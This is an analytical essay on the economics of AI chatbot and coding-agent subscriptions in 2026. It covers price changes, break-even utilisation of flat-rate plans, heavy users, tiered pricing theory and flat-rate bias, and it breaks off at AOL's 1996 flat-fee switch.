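Providers can change how much work a plan includes without changing its monthly fee. OpenAI doubled the amount of agent and coding work in its $100 and $500 Pro plans on 29 October 2026, according to oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026), a Japanese log of price changes with links to official announcements. OpenAI also dropped a reduction in the $200 plan's allowance that it had announced a month earlier. The doubling halves the price of each unit of work for subscribers who use their full allowance, but neither decision affects those who use only a tenth of it.

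API prices both rose and fell during the second half of the year. The table combines entries from oaoage with Google's price list and a report by Forkast, a news site.

| Date | Change | Price per million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2026 | Anthropic cancels a September increase for Claude Sonnet 5 | Stays at $2 input and $10 output, not $3 and $15 | oaoage |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic cuts the price of cached input with the release of Claude Fable 5.1 | $1.00 to $0.25 | Forkast |
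| 7 October 2026 | Anthropic cuts the price of cached input for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.20 to $0.10 | oaoage |
| 5 November 2026 | Google cuts the price of video from Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash by 30% | Now $12 output | oaoage |
| 1 December 2026 | Google's discount on Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon ends | $2 input and $10 output to $4 and $20 | Google Cloud |
| 1 January 2027 (planned) | Google's discount on Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash ends | $0.75 input and $3.75 output to $1.50 and $7.50 | Google Cloud |

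Google's separate page for API developers lists the same January date and prices for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.6 Flash. Both of Google's increases double what developers pay, but they don't show that its costs have risen, because the lower prices were temporary discounts from the start. Google Cloud's notes describe the discounts as credits worth half of what a customer spends. Anthropic's cancelled increase shows that a planned rise doesn't always happen.

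Cheaper cached input matters most for agents. In the earlier example of an hour of agent work, 4.75 million of the 5 million input tokens were repeats. Those repeats would have cost $4.75 at Fable's old rate, compared with $1.19 at the new one. The basic prices of $10 for input and $50 for output stayed the same, so a person asking short, unrelated questions would have saved almost nothing.

In its filing for a public share sale, Anthropic estimated that price reductions on new models and discounts in customers' contracts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. The estimate includes the contract discounts, so the effect of list-price cuts alone must be smaller. Revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If customers had bought just as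 much at the higher prices, it would have grown by about $6 billion instead of $5.4 billion. They probably would have bought less, since lower prices were part of the reason to use more.

### Falling costs or investors' money

Low prices could reflect low costs, or they could reflect firms selling below cost to win customers while investors cover the losses. Ethan Ding's essay "tokens are getting more expensive", which *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025) quotes at length, begins with a company whose founder knows that consumers won't pay more than $20 a month and therefore charges at cost, giving up profit for growth.

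Axios argued in March 2026 that investor funding was keeping AI prices low. It compared AI companies to Uber and Amazon, which also attracted customers with low prices. OpenAI and Anthropic had taken in 74% of all venture capital that February, and OpenAI was on course to use up $14 billion in 2026. Cheap consumer subscriptions were among the most heavily subsidised products. May Habib, the chief executive of the AI company Writer, predicted that the labs would go public and then raise prices "because they have to".

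Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's losses include training, so they don't show that it loses money on its answers. Axios asserts that the lab loses money on every complex query, but the same article puts Anthropic's margin at about 40% in 2025. At that margin, the average query must have earned more than it cost, though expensive ones may still have lost money.

Heavy users of coding plans are another common example. PYMNTS cites an estimate that they can use Anthropic's $200 plan for work that would cost $600 to $1,500 at API list prices. That amount is the work's *API-equivalent value*, and the provider's own cost may be much lower. Anthropic loses money on such a subscriber only if its own cost exceeds a third of the list price in the $600 case, or 13% in the $1,500 case.

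Anthropic's finances don't fit a simple story of investor subsidy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the company's filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A company selling most of its output below cost would have spent much more of its investors' money.

The prices of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, also make it hard to believe that OpenAI and Anthropic sell GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 below cost. Several companies can offer the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run, and few would want to charge less for long. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested 20 models' knowledge of a range of subjects and recorded their prices in September and October. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, scored 0.340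 out of 1 and cost $0.42 per million output tokens. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.311 and cost $2.00, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.213 and cost $5.00. This is one test of factual knowledge, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models may be better at other things or more expensive to run.

Competition explains the timing of the 2026 price cuts better than falling costs do. Google cut the price of its cheapest plan by more than a third in June, midway through a seven-month period in which Zhu finds no fall in API prices for a given capability. Anthropic lowered its prices in the third quarter even though it was paying more for some of its computing. Nolan reports that capacity rented on short notice cost Anthropic significantly more than capacity under long contracts, and that its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. At that margin, Anthropic could still fund the price cuts from its earnings, but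 OpenAI and Google may be in a different position.

Distinguishing falling costs from investor subsidies would require the gross margin on each plan over several quarters. A provider whose costs are falling can cut its fees or raise its allowances and keep the same margin. If investors are subsidizing the plans, the margin will be close to zero or negative, and the provider will have to raise prices or tighten limits when funding becomes scarce. Prices after the companies go public would also be useful evidence, provided the comparison uses standard prices, since an increase could otherwise reflect the end of an introductory offer.

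Company-wide figures don't show whether consumer plans make money. Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from metered use and 21% from subscriptions, according to Sacra. It could therefore be profitable as a whole and still lose money on its $20 and $200 plans. In that case, business customers who pay by the token would be subsidizing subscribers.

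## When a flat-rate subscription covers its costs

A provider makes money on flat-rate subscribers who use the service a little and loses money on those who use it a lot, so whether the fees cover the costs depends on average use. Outsiders can't see that average, but they can estimate how high it would have to be before the provider loses money.

### The margin on a plan

A plan's *allowance* is the most usage it permits in a given period, and *utilisation* is the share of the allowance that a subscriber uses. The plan's margin depends on four quantities:

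- *P*, the monthly fee
- *V*, the API-equivalent value of the full allowance, meaning what it would cost at API list prices
- *u*, the average utilisation
- *g*, the provider's gross margin on API sales at list prices

At list prices, the average subscriber's usage is worth *u* × *V*. Each dollar of that costs the provider 1 − *g* to serve, so the average subscriber costs *u* × *V* × (1 − *g*). Subtracting this from the fee, and dividing the result by the fee, gives the margin:

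margin = 1 − *u* × *V* × (1 − *g*) / *P*

*Break-even utilisation* is the average utilisation at which serving the subscribers costs as much as they pay. Setting the margin to zero gives:

break-even utilisation = *P* / (*V* × (1 − *g*))

Suppose a $20 plan allows up to $400 of use at list prices, and the provider's API margin is 75%. Serving the full allowance then costs the provider $100. If subscribers use 10% of it on average, each costs $10 and the plan's margin is 50%. At 20%, the cost equals the fee.

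The list price doesn't affect the result. If the provider halved its list prices and nothing else changed, the same allowance would be worth $200, but each dollar of it would cost 50 cents to serve instead of 25, so the full allowance would still cost $100. *V* is useful because outsiders can measure it, while they can't see the provider's costs. The result is a gross margin, so a plan that only breaks even contributes nothing to training, salaries or the cost of free users.

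### What SemiAnalysis found

SemiAnalysis measured *V* in June 2026. It bought six plans from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran long coding tasks on each until it reached the weekly limit. It then calculated what a month of such use would cost at API list prices. The maximum was about $8,000 on Anthropic's $200 plan and $14,000 on OpenAI's. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, people had commonly believed that a $200 plan stopped at about $2,000 of use.

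*The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026), an analysis by the AI benchmarking site CodeSOTA, lists the maximum for all six plans. The last three columns show the results of the break-even formula at three possible API margins.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Maximum API-equivalent use per month | Break-even at 50% API margin | Break-even at 75% | Break-even at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
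| Claude Pro | $20 | $400 | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Claude Max 5x | $100 | $2,000 | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | 5% | 10% | 17% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $700 | 5.7% | 11.4% | 19% |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | $3,500 | 5.7% | 11.4% | 19% |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | 2.9% | 5.7% | 9.5% |

SemiAnalysis assumed that list prices were four times the cost of producing the tokens, a 75% margin, so the 75% column matches the break-even points that Tom's Hardware and TechSpot reported.

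Serving the full allowance would cost OpenAI less than $14,000. The cost would be $3,500 at a 75% margin, $7,000 at 50%, and $2,100 at 85%. In all three cases, OpenAI would lose money on a subscriber who used the full allowance, but the loss would be more than three times as large at a 50% margin as at 85%.

Press reports and blogs have often blurred this difference. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* explains that the figures are retail prices, well above the providers' own costs, yet it also describes a fully used plan as $14,000 of computing. DSHR's Blog's *AI's Affordability Crisis* (2026) calculates that Anthropic subsidises its business customers by up to 40 times and OpenAI by up to 70 times, assuming API prices aren't below cost. Those multiples would be right only if list prices equalled cost. At a 75% margin, the full allowance costs 10 times the fee on the Claude plan and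 17.5 times on the ChatGPT plan. The calculation also doesn't suit large businesses, because both companies were charging enterprise customers API prices for their use by April 2026, according to Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*.

### How much the assumed margin matters

The API margin is uncertain enough to change whether a subscription covers its costs. At 8% average utilisation, the $200 ChatGPT plan would lose money if the margin were 75% and make a profit if it were 85%.

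For a low case, PitchBook (2026) estimates Anthropic's company-wide gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026, though that figure includes subscriptions. For a high case, *SemiAnalysis Tokenomics* (Fireside Alpha, 2026) summarises a July discussion in which SemiAnalysis' analysts put Anthropic's API margin above 85%. The summary repeats the break-even points of 5.7% to 10%, but those assume a 75% margin. At 85%, they would be 9.5% to 17%. The summary also values the full allowance of OpenAI's plan at $12,000 instead of $14,000, which would raise the plan's break-even point to 11% at an 85% margin.

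DSHR's Blog calls the assumption that tokens sell for four times their cost implausible, but it gives no cost estimate of its own. CodeSOTA estimated the cost by starting from the figures DeepSeek published for its own service in 2025 and running 100,000 simulations with different values for model size, chip cost, hardware efficiency and hardware load. In the middle 80% of the results, a million output tokens cost between $1.17 and $4.73. Anthropic's list price for its Opus models was $25 at the time, which implies a margin of 81% to 95%. For OpenAI, CodeSOTA used a price of $10 and got 53% to 88%, but its own price table lists GPT-5.5 at $30, which would give 84% to 96%. These results only weakly support the 85% column, because the sizes of both companies' models are guesses.

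CodeSOTA's other argument is less convincing, because OpenAI only needs to break even on the average subscriber. CodeSOTA reasons that no business would give away usage worth 70 times the subscription price unless the list price were almost all profit. For OpenAI to break even on a subscriber who uses the full $14,000, its API margin would have to be at least 98.6%. But CodeSOTA concedes that the average is what matters when it compares the heaviest users to gym members who turn up every day.

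Assuming the same margin for both companies can also be misleading. If Anthropic's API margin were 75% and OpenAI's were 86%, their $200 plans would both break even when subscribers used about 10% of their allowances. The ChatGPT plan's larger allowance therefore doesn't necessarily make it less profitable.

A promotion probably also inflated the June figures. Anthropic raised the weekly limits of its coding agent by 50% from 13 May to 31 August (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). SemiAnalysis announced its results on 10 June, so it probably ran at least some of the test under the higher limits. If it ran the whole test under them, the normal maximum on the $200 Claude plan would be about $5,300 and the break-even point at a 75% margin would be 15%. In October 2026, OpenAI doubled the coding allowance on its $100 plan, which would cut that plan's break-even point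 from 11.4% to 5.7% if nothing else had changed since June.

### A few heavy users can decide the result

By SemiAnalysis' figures, a full allowance on the $200 Claude plan costs Anthropic $2,000 a month. If 90% of subscribers use 2% of the allowance and the other 10% use 40%, a light user costs $40 a month and a heavy user costs $800. The average cost per subscriber is then $116, which leaves a margin of 42%.

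If heavy users become 20% of subscribers, the average cost rises to $192 and the margin falls to 4%, even though no individual uses more and the fee, the allowance and the cost per token stay the same. The plan loses money once heavy users exceed 21% of subscribers. The $200 ChatGPT plan, where a full allowance costs $3,500 at the same API margin, would lose about 1.5% of revenue even with the first mix of subscribers, and 68% with the second.

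Most subscribers in both examples are light users who cost far less than they pay. Tom's Guide argues that the plans survive because the typical user stays well below the break-even point. It gives no data for this, and a plan could lose money even if its typical user were profitable. With 25% heavy users on the Claude plan, for example, three-quarters of subscribers would be profitable, but the average cost per subscriber would still be $230.

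Raising the fee may not help if light users are the ones who leave. Suppose Anthropic started from the mix with 20% heavy users and raised the fee to $250, and half of the light users cancelled while every heavy user stayed. Heavy users would then make up a third of subscribers, and the average cost would rise to $293, turning a small profit into a loss. TechSpot notes that higher prices or tighter access could also slow the growth that subscriptions have brought.

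### How a generous plan attracts expensive customers

OpenAI ran into this problem with its first $200 plan. Altman admitted in January 2025, a month after the launch, that the plan was losing money. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he had chosen the price himself and thought it would make money. The plan offered unlimited access to o1, so utilisation can't be measured as a share of a full allowance. If Altman meant the cost of serving subscribers, the average one must have cost more than $200 a month. At an API margin of 75%, that is more than $800 of use at list prices. However, Altman gave no figures, and the first month's buyers may have been unusually heavy users.

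An offer priced for the average customer appeals most to customers who cost more than average, a problem economists call *adverse selection*. Someone who would use $1,000 of tokens a month at API list prices saves $800 by buying a $200 plan, while someone who would use $50 has little financial reason to subscribe.

At a 75% margin, $200 covers the cost of $800 of use at list prices, so a subscriber who uses between $200 and $800 pays less than under metered pricing and still earns the provider a profit. For a subscription price *P* and margin *g*, the break-even point is *P* / (1 − *g*), so it would be $400 at a margin of 50% and about $1,330 at 85%. The size of the allowance doesn't change the break-even point, but it determines how far beyond it a subscriber can go. If the $200 ChatGPT plan had really stopped at $2,000 of use, the worst case would have cost OpenAI $500 a month instead of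 $3,500.

Some people who would use less than $200 worth also subscribe, perhaps because they want a predictable bill or a feature that cheaper plans lack. The provider needs their fees to help pay for the heavy users, but the largest plans are designed to appeal to people who need more. Anthropic's $200 plan costs twice as much as its $100 plan, but in June it allowed four times as much use. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* cites findings from the bank PNC that the vast majority of households paying for AI spend $20 a month.

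Purchase records suggest that many people who already pay for one coding tool also buy one of the larger plans. YipitData's *21.4% of Cursor Subscribers Paid for Claude Max*, which uses a panel of American shoppers' emailed receipts, found that 21.4% of subscribers to Cursor, an AI code editor, had also paid for one of Anthropic's $100 or $200 plans between June 2025 and August 2026. The share was 11.1% among subscribers to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, who didn't use Cursor. The receipts don't show how much these customers used the plans.

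Business budgets suggest how expensive such customers could be. SemiAnalysis describes a cybersecurity company that gives its junior technical staff a soft limit of $800 a month for AI and its senior staff $1,600 to $4,000. If those budgets were spent at API list prices, and the same people did the same work on $200 plans, a provider with a 75% margin on API prices would just break even on the junior staff. Each senior employee would cost $400 to $1,000 a month to serve. The budgets are upper limits, so actual spending may be lower, but costs near these levels would explain why providers would rather meter these customers.

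A flat fee also changes what people do after they subscribe, because another hour of work adds nothing to the bill. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes a system of agents that continuously test and change two pieces of software in commercial use. Its main agent runs on the $200 Claude plan. Each month, the whole system costs about $350 and produces more than 600 accepted code changes. Since the cost is fixed, the paper treats the marginal cost as effectively zero. That is true for the buyer, but additional work still uses Anthropic's computing capacity.

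### Subscribers who used thousands of dollars' worth

Willison subscribes to the $100 plans from both Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026 Willison checked the previous 30 days of use with ccusage, a program that estimates what a subscriber's use would have cost at API list prices. It estimated $1,199.79 for Claude Code and $980.37 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so Willison paid $200 for use that would have cost $2,180.16 at those prices.

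That is about 60% of the maximum SemiAnalysis found for the $100 Claude plan and 28% for the ChatGPT one. At a 75% API margin, Willison's use would have cost Anthropic about $300 and OpenAI about $245. To break even, Anthropic would have needed an API margin of about 92% and OpenAI about 90%. Willison describes himself as a "moderately heavy user" and doesn't leave agents running day and night.

Some mathematicians use their subscriptions heavily. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) describes using Codex to autoformalise a topology textbook, which means translating mathematics written for people into code that a proof checker can verify. Urban began with $20 subscriptions, but they ran out so quickly that Urban spent most of the time waiting for the weekly limit to reset. After moving to the $200 ChatGPT plan, Urban wrote a script that checked the agent's screen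 every minute and sent an instruction to continue whenever the agent had stopped. Urban estimates that the script sent this instruction 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks.

The agent wrote about 130,000 lines in that time, and Urban's share of the monthly fee for the period was about $100. Urban also recorded ccusage's estimate every hour, and over one 50-hour stretch it rose by $658, or about $13 an hour. At a 75% margin, those 50 hours alone cost OpenAI about $165, more than Urban paid for the whole fortnight.

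These readings also allow a rough check on the SemiAnalysis result. Urban's first weekly allowance lasted six and a half days. At $13 an hour, that is a little over $2,000 a week, or nearly $9,000 a month. The model and limits differed from those in June, and the agent may not have kept up that pace all week, but the estimate is much closer to $14,000 than the old belief of $2,000 was.

Urban's agent also wasted almost four hours repeating a step 11 times while trying to prove one theorem. At the same hourly rate, a metered customer would have paid around $50 for the mistake. Urban paid nothing extra, so he had little reason to watch for such mistakes.

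Other research groups have used subscriptions in the same way. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) formalised the main theorems of seven research papers, spending about $1,200 on Claude subscriptions over six months. The same usage would have cost $13,681 at API list prices. One month of a $200 ChatGPT plan covered all the GPT-5.5 experiments in *LeanFlow* (2026), another paper on formalising mathematics.

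In two of the runs by Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, about 95% of the API-equivalent value came from cached text. The formula uses a single margin for every kind of token, but for agents the margin on cached text matters most, and it may be quite different from the margin on output. List prices for cached text can also change sharply. When Anthropic cut the price of Fable's cached input in September 2026, the API-equivalent value of an agent's work on that model fell, though the work was no cheaper to serve.

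### How much of their allowance subscribers use

These heavy users wrote about their subscriptions partly because they were getting such a good deal, so their usage is a poor guide to the average. No reliable figure for average utilisation of any of these plans appears to be public. SemiAnalysis measured how much a subscriber could use, so its break-even points don't show that any plan loses money. Without a utilisation figure, Tom's Hardware can't support its claim that the arrangement is "certainly unsustainable".

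The closest thing to public data comes from a browser extension that tracks how near people are to their Claude limits. In late November 2026, Claude Tuner's *Claude Usage Statistics* reported an average daily peak of 25% for users on Pro, 29% on Max and 45% on a tier it labels "Ultra". All three are above SemiAnalysis' break-even points for Anthropic, but the two measures aren't comparable because Claude has a five-hour limit as well as a weekly one. Someone who reaches 45% of the five-hour limit in the afternoon and then stops has used far less than 45% of the weekly limit. People who install a usage tracker are also more likely than others to worry about running out.

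The differences in use between tiers may be more informative than the absolute levels. Claude Tuner estimates that its Ultra users consume 717,000 tokens a day, 17 times as many as its Pro users. It also finds that 11% of Ultra users average a daily peak of 80% or more of their limit, compared with 2% of Pro users. If ordinary subscribers behave similarly, the largest plans attract people who use a larger share of their allowance, even though that allowance is larger, as adverse selection would predict.

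In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude Code and expected them to affect "less than 5% of users", according to *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, a discussion started by thebestmoshe. That figure barely limits what average utilisation could be. If 5% of subscribers used their full allowance, the average would be about 6% if the rest used 1% of theirs and 52.5% if the rest used half.

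CodeSOTA estimates average subscription utilisation from company-wide margins, which press reports put at 33% for OpenAI and about 40% for Anthropic in 2025. It assumes that API sales bring in 40% of revenue at a 92% margin, and that every subscription is as generous as the $200 Claude plan. Its estimate is between 20% and 35%. Solving its equation for the reported margins gives a narrower range of 30% to 33%, which includes the 31% at which such a plan would break even.

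This estimate could be too high or too low. It counts the cost of serving free users as use by subscribers, which makes it too high. But it also assumes that every plan is like the $200 Claude plan, while the $20 plans that most paying households choose offer less use per dollar, which makes it too low. If every plan were like Claude Pro, the same equation would give 59% to 66%. The assumed API margin has an even larger effect. Using SemiAnalysis' 75% instead of 92%, and again treating every plan like the $200 Claude plan, gives utilisation of 8% to 10%. The reported company margins are therefore consistent with average utilisation anywhere from about 8% to 66%.

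## How firms divide customers among price tiers

A provider with only one flat-rate plan charges someone who asks ten questions a week as much as someone whose AI agents run all night. It can't tell the two apart when they sign up, but it can offer several plans and let customers sort themselves. By late November 2026, OpenAI sold five paid plans for individuals, Google four and Anthropic three. Google's range began as a single "AI Premium" plan, according to TechCabal's *Google’s new AI subscription plans explained* (2026).

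### Plans on sale in late November 2026

The table lists monthly US prices before tax. Google's entries come from its *Get more out of Gemini*, and most of the Claude entries come from Anthropic's comparison page as of 25 November. The ChatGPT entries draw on help pages and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, and show models as of October, before GPT-6.2 came out. Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, and Work is ChatGPT's mode for longer office tasks.

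| Plan | Price | Models | Allowance | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | Unlimited text chats; limited images and uploads | May show ads |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna | Unlimited text chats; more images and uploads | Longer memory; may show ads |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | Includes some Work and Codex use | No ads |
| ChatGPT Pro 100 | $100 | Adds GPT-6 Astra for the hardest questions | More Work and Codex use than Plus | Always-on agents in some countries |
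| ChatGPT Pro 200 | $200 | As Pro 100 | More than Pro 100 | Unlimited voice conversation |
| ChatGPT Pro 500 | $500 | As Pro 100 | The most of the three Pro plans | "Ultrafast" mode |
| Claude Free | $0 | Sonnet, Haiku | Limited | Up to five projects |
| Claude Pro | $20 | Adds Opus; Fable costs extra | Base for the two plans below | Claude Code |
| Claude Max | $100 | Adds Fable, for up to half the weekly allowance | 5 times Pro | $100 of API credits a month |
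| Claude Ultra | $200 | As Max | 10 times Pro per week | $200 of API credits a month; no five-hour limit for verified accounts |
| Google Free | $0 | Chosen automatically | Base for Plus and Pro | 15 GB of storage |
| Google AI Plus | $4.99 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 2 times Free | 400 GB; 200 video credits |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | Adds Gemini 4 Neon | 4 times Free | 5 TB; 1,000 video credits; YouTube Premium Lite |
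| Google AI Ultra 5x | $99.99 | Adds Gemini 4 Carbon | 5 times AI Pro | At least 20 TB; 10,000 video credits; YouTube Premium for a family |
| Google AI Ultra 20x | $199.99 | As Ultra 5x | 20 times AI Pro | As Ultra 5x, with 25,000 video credits |

The Go and Plus prices come from Sacra's company profile *OpenAI*. Claude Ultra's price comes from EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), which reports that Anthropic called the plan Max 20x until the end of October. The table doesn't include Google's Black Friday discounts of up to 50% for some members.

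Other companies have similar ranges. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a $200 plan with 20 times the usage of its Pro plan.

### What each step up buys

A more expensive plan can offer a better product or more use of the same product. Under the limits on spoken conversation that OpenAI set on 9 September 2026, the Go and Plus plans each allowed three hours a day, but Go used a smaller voice model. The $100 Pro plan used the same model as Plus but allowed 15 hours a day, and the $200 plan had no limit.

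The difference between ChatGPT's Free and Go tiers has shrunk. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed "more messages" among Go's advantages. Two months later, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, the $8 now mostly buys more images, file uploads and data analysis.

A small model makes unlimited text affordable. According to Sacra, GPT-6 Luna cost developers $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens in October 2026, a twentieth of the price of GPT-6.1 Sol. A chat with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens therefore costs 0.045 cents on Luna and 0.9 cents on Sol. At those list prices, Go's $8 monthly fee covers nearly 600 Luna chats a day, while Plus's $20 covers 74 Sol chats a day. For people who mainly chat, the better model is probably the most expensive thing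 Plus adds to Go.

Anthropic's and Google's $100 plans cost five times as much as their $20 plans and include five times the usage. OpenAI's $100 plan launched in April 2026 with five times the Codex allowance of its $20 plan, and a promotion doubled that allowance until the end of May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan targets Claude Max* (2026). The larger plans also include more expensive models. For example, Claude Pro subscribers must buy credits to use Fable, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*.

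Among Google's cheaper plans, AI Pro costs four times as much as AI Plus but allows only twice as much use. A customer has to value the better model, the extra storage or the YouTube subscription to find the upgrade worthwhile.

The companies differ more between their $100 and $200 tiers. For twice the price, Google gives four times as much use, while Claude Ultra gives twice as much weekly use as Max. SemiAnalysis, however, had measured a fourfold difference between the Claude plans in June. Both Claude plans include API credits equal to the subscription fee, so a Max subscriber who claims and spends them all gets $100 of API use at list prices, plus the rest of the plan, for $100. If Anthropic makes a profit on its API, the credits cost it less than $100.

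Google's video credits also cost less each on higher-priced plans. If someone bought a plan only for these credits, each would cost 2.5 cents on AI Plus, 2 cents on AI Pro, 1 cent on the $99.99 plan and 0.8 cents on the $199.99 plan.

OpenAI's $500 plan adds speed as well as a larger allowance. Ultrafast mode uses up the allowance at eight times the standard rate, according to OpenAI, so a subscriber who always used it would get an eighth as much work done. In 2025 The Decoder reported that OpenAI appeared to be considering much higher prices for specialised agents, of up to $20,000 a month.

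### Why a menu earns more than a single plan

Economists worked out the theory of such menus long before AI subscriptions existed. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, analysed a monopolist that sells several qualities of a product to buyers who value quality differently. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Monopoly with Incomplete Information*, applied similar reasoning to quantities. In both papers, the seller knows what types of customer exist but not which type each customer is. Customers reveal their type through the plan they choose, as long as the prices give each type a reason to pick the plan meant for it.

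Suppose a provider has nine light users and one heavy user, and can offer a small plan and a large one. The table shows the most each person would pay per month and what each plan costs to serve.

| | Small plan | Large plan |
|---|---|---|
| Value to each light user | $25 | $30 |
| Value to the heavy user | $60 | $260 |
| Cost of serving one subscriber | $5 | $60 |

If the provider sells only the small plan at $25, all ten people subscribe and it earns 10 × ($25 − $5) = $200. If it sells only the large plan at $260, only the heavy user subscribes, and the provider again earns $260 − $60 = $200.

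Selling both plans earns more, but the provider can no longer charge $260 for the large one. The heavy user could buy the small plan for $25 and get $60 of value from it, a gain of $35. The large plan has to offer at least the same gain, so its highest possible price is:

price of the large plan = $260 − ($60 − $25) = $225

At $225, light users stay with the small plan because the large one is worth only $30 to them. The heavy user gains $35 from either plan and is assumed to take the large one. The provider then earns 9 × ($25 − $5) + ($225 − $60) = $345.

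Setting the price slightly too high would be expensive. At $230, the heavy user gains $30 from the large plan and $35 from the small one, so they choose the small one. The provider then sells ten small plans, and its earnings fall back to $200. If it charges $220 to be safe, it gives up only $5.

Mussa and Rosen also showed why a seller may deliberately make its cheap version worse. Suppose the provider removes a feature from the small plan that heavy users care about. The plan's value falls from $25 to $24 for a light user and from $60 to $45 for the heavy user. The provider has to lower the small plan's price to $24, but it can raise the large plan's price to $260 − ($45 − $24) = $239. Its earnings rise from $345 to $350, even though the small plan still costs $5 to provide. With 20 light users for every heavy one, it would lose $20 on the small plans and gain only $14 on the large one,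 so it would keep the feature.

A feature's absence from a cheap plan is weak evidence that it is expensive to provide. Anthropic probably does save computing power by leaving Fable out of Claude Pro, since Fable 5.2, the latest version, has twice the list price of Opus 5.5. Limiting free users to five projects (folders for related chats and files) can't save much, but it gives people who organise a lot of work in Claude a reason to pay.

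Maskin and Riley found that, under certain conditions, a seller's most profitable menu charges the largest buyers less per unit. Google's pricing fits that result, since its top plan charges less per video credit than its lower plans. Anthropic's weekly allowances rise in proportion to the fee, so subscribers to its larger plans get no such discount.

Unlike the plans in the example, real AI plans cap usage, and the cost of serving a subscriber depends on how much of that allowance they use. If serving the heavy user on the small plan cost $20, selling only that plan would earn $185 instead of $200, which makes the menu more attractive. But if serving the same person on the large plan cost $230, the menu would earn only $175. Sorting customers by price works only if the large plan's allowance is small enough for its fee to cover the cost of serving them.

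The way OpenAI and Anthropic describe their plans fits the idea that different types of users choose different plans. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI recommended Plus for "lighter use" and the $100 plan for people who need advanced tools throughout the week. Anthropic introduced Max because its most active users' top request was more access, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic launches new Max plan for Claude AI*.

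The theory assumes a monopoly, so competition limits how closely the three companies can follow it. All three have plans at about $20, $100 and $200, so they seem to watch one another's prices as well as their own customers. The Next Web describes OpenAI's $100 plan as a direct response to Claude Max. The $100 plan also filled a gap in OpenAI's range, because someone who valued a larger allowance at $120 would not have paid $200 for it. But a middle plan can lose money if people who would have paid $200 move down to it. OpenAI also closed the $200 plan to new subscribers at one point, then reopened it on 29 September 2026.

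### Why people choose flat fees that cost them more

The theory assumes that people pick the plan that gives them the best value, but many pay a flat fee when metered pricing would be cheaper. Economists call this *flat-rate bias*.

Train, McFadden and Ben-Akiva (1987) studied households' preference for flat rates in *The Demand for Local Telephone Service*. They used a 1984 survey of 434 American households that could choose among five kinds of local service. Two charged for calls, either from the first call or beyond a basic amount, and three allowed unlimited calls within areas of different sizes. Of these households, 238 (55%) had an unlimited service. People who call a lot save money with a flat rate, so this share alone doesn't show a bias toward flat rates. The researchers therefore built a statistical model that estimated each household's choice of service together with the number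 and length of its calls. They found that households preferred flat rates even when their calls would have cost the same under metered pricing.

*Paying Too Much and Being Happy About It* (Lambrecht and Skiera, 2006) looked for the same bias among more than 10,000 customers of an internet provider. The study calculated what each customer's actual use over several months would have cost under the provider's other tariffs. Customers on the flat rate who would have paid less on another tariff had a flat-rate bias, while those who paid by use when the flat rate would have been cheaper had a pay-per-use bias.

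They considered four explanations for flat-rate bias, which also make sense for AI:

- A flat fee works as insurance against a large bill. Someone whose metered use would cost $10, $10 and $35 in successive months might prefer to pay $20 every month, though this costs $5 more in total.
- A running meter can spoil the enjoyment of using a service. A person who has to pay for every answer may hesitate before asking a follow-up question.
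- Comparing tariffs takes effort, and few people know how many tokens they use.
- People overestimate how much they will use the service.

Lambrecht and Skiera found that customers who overpaid under metered pricing were more likely to cancel, while those who overpaid for a flat rate were not significantly more likely to do so. An AI provider can therefore hope to keep its most profitable subscribers, who pay the full fee but use little.

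A light user can pay much more for a subscription than the same usage would cost through the API. Ten short chats a day with GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $2.70 a month at API list prices, while Plus costs $20. Part of the $17.30 difference pays for the ChatGPT app, its memory and its image tools, which the API doesn't include and this user may want. Outsiders therefore can't measure the bias among ChatGPT subscribers from prices alone.

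Some heavy users also want a fixed bill. Cursor introduced its $200 plan partly because "power users" had asked for something more predictable than usage-based pricing. A flat fee may also cost them less than paying by usage.

### AOL's switch to a flat fee

America Online (AOL) was the largest American online service in the mid-1990s. Its standard plan cost $9.95 a month for five hours, plus $2.95 for each additional hour. In December 1996, it began offering unlimited use for $19.95 a month, which was cheaper than the old plan for anyone online more than about 8.4 hours a month, or 17 minutes a day.

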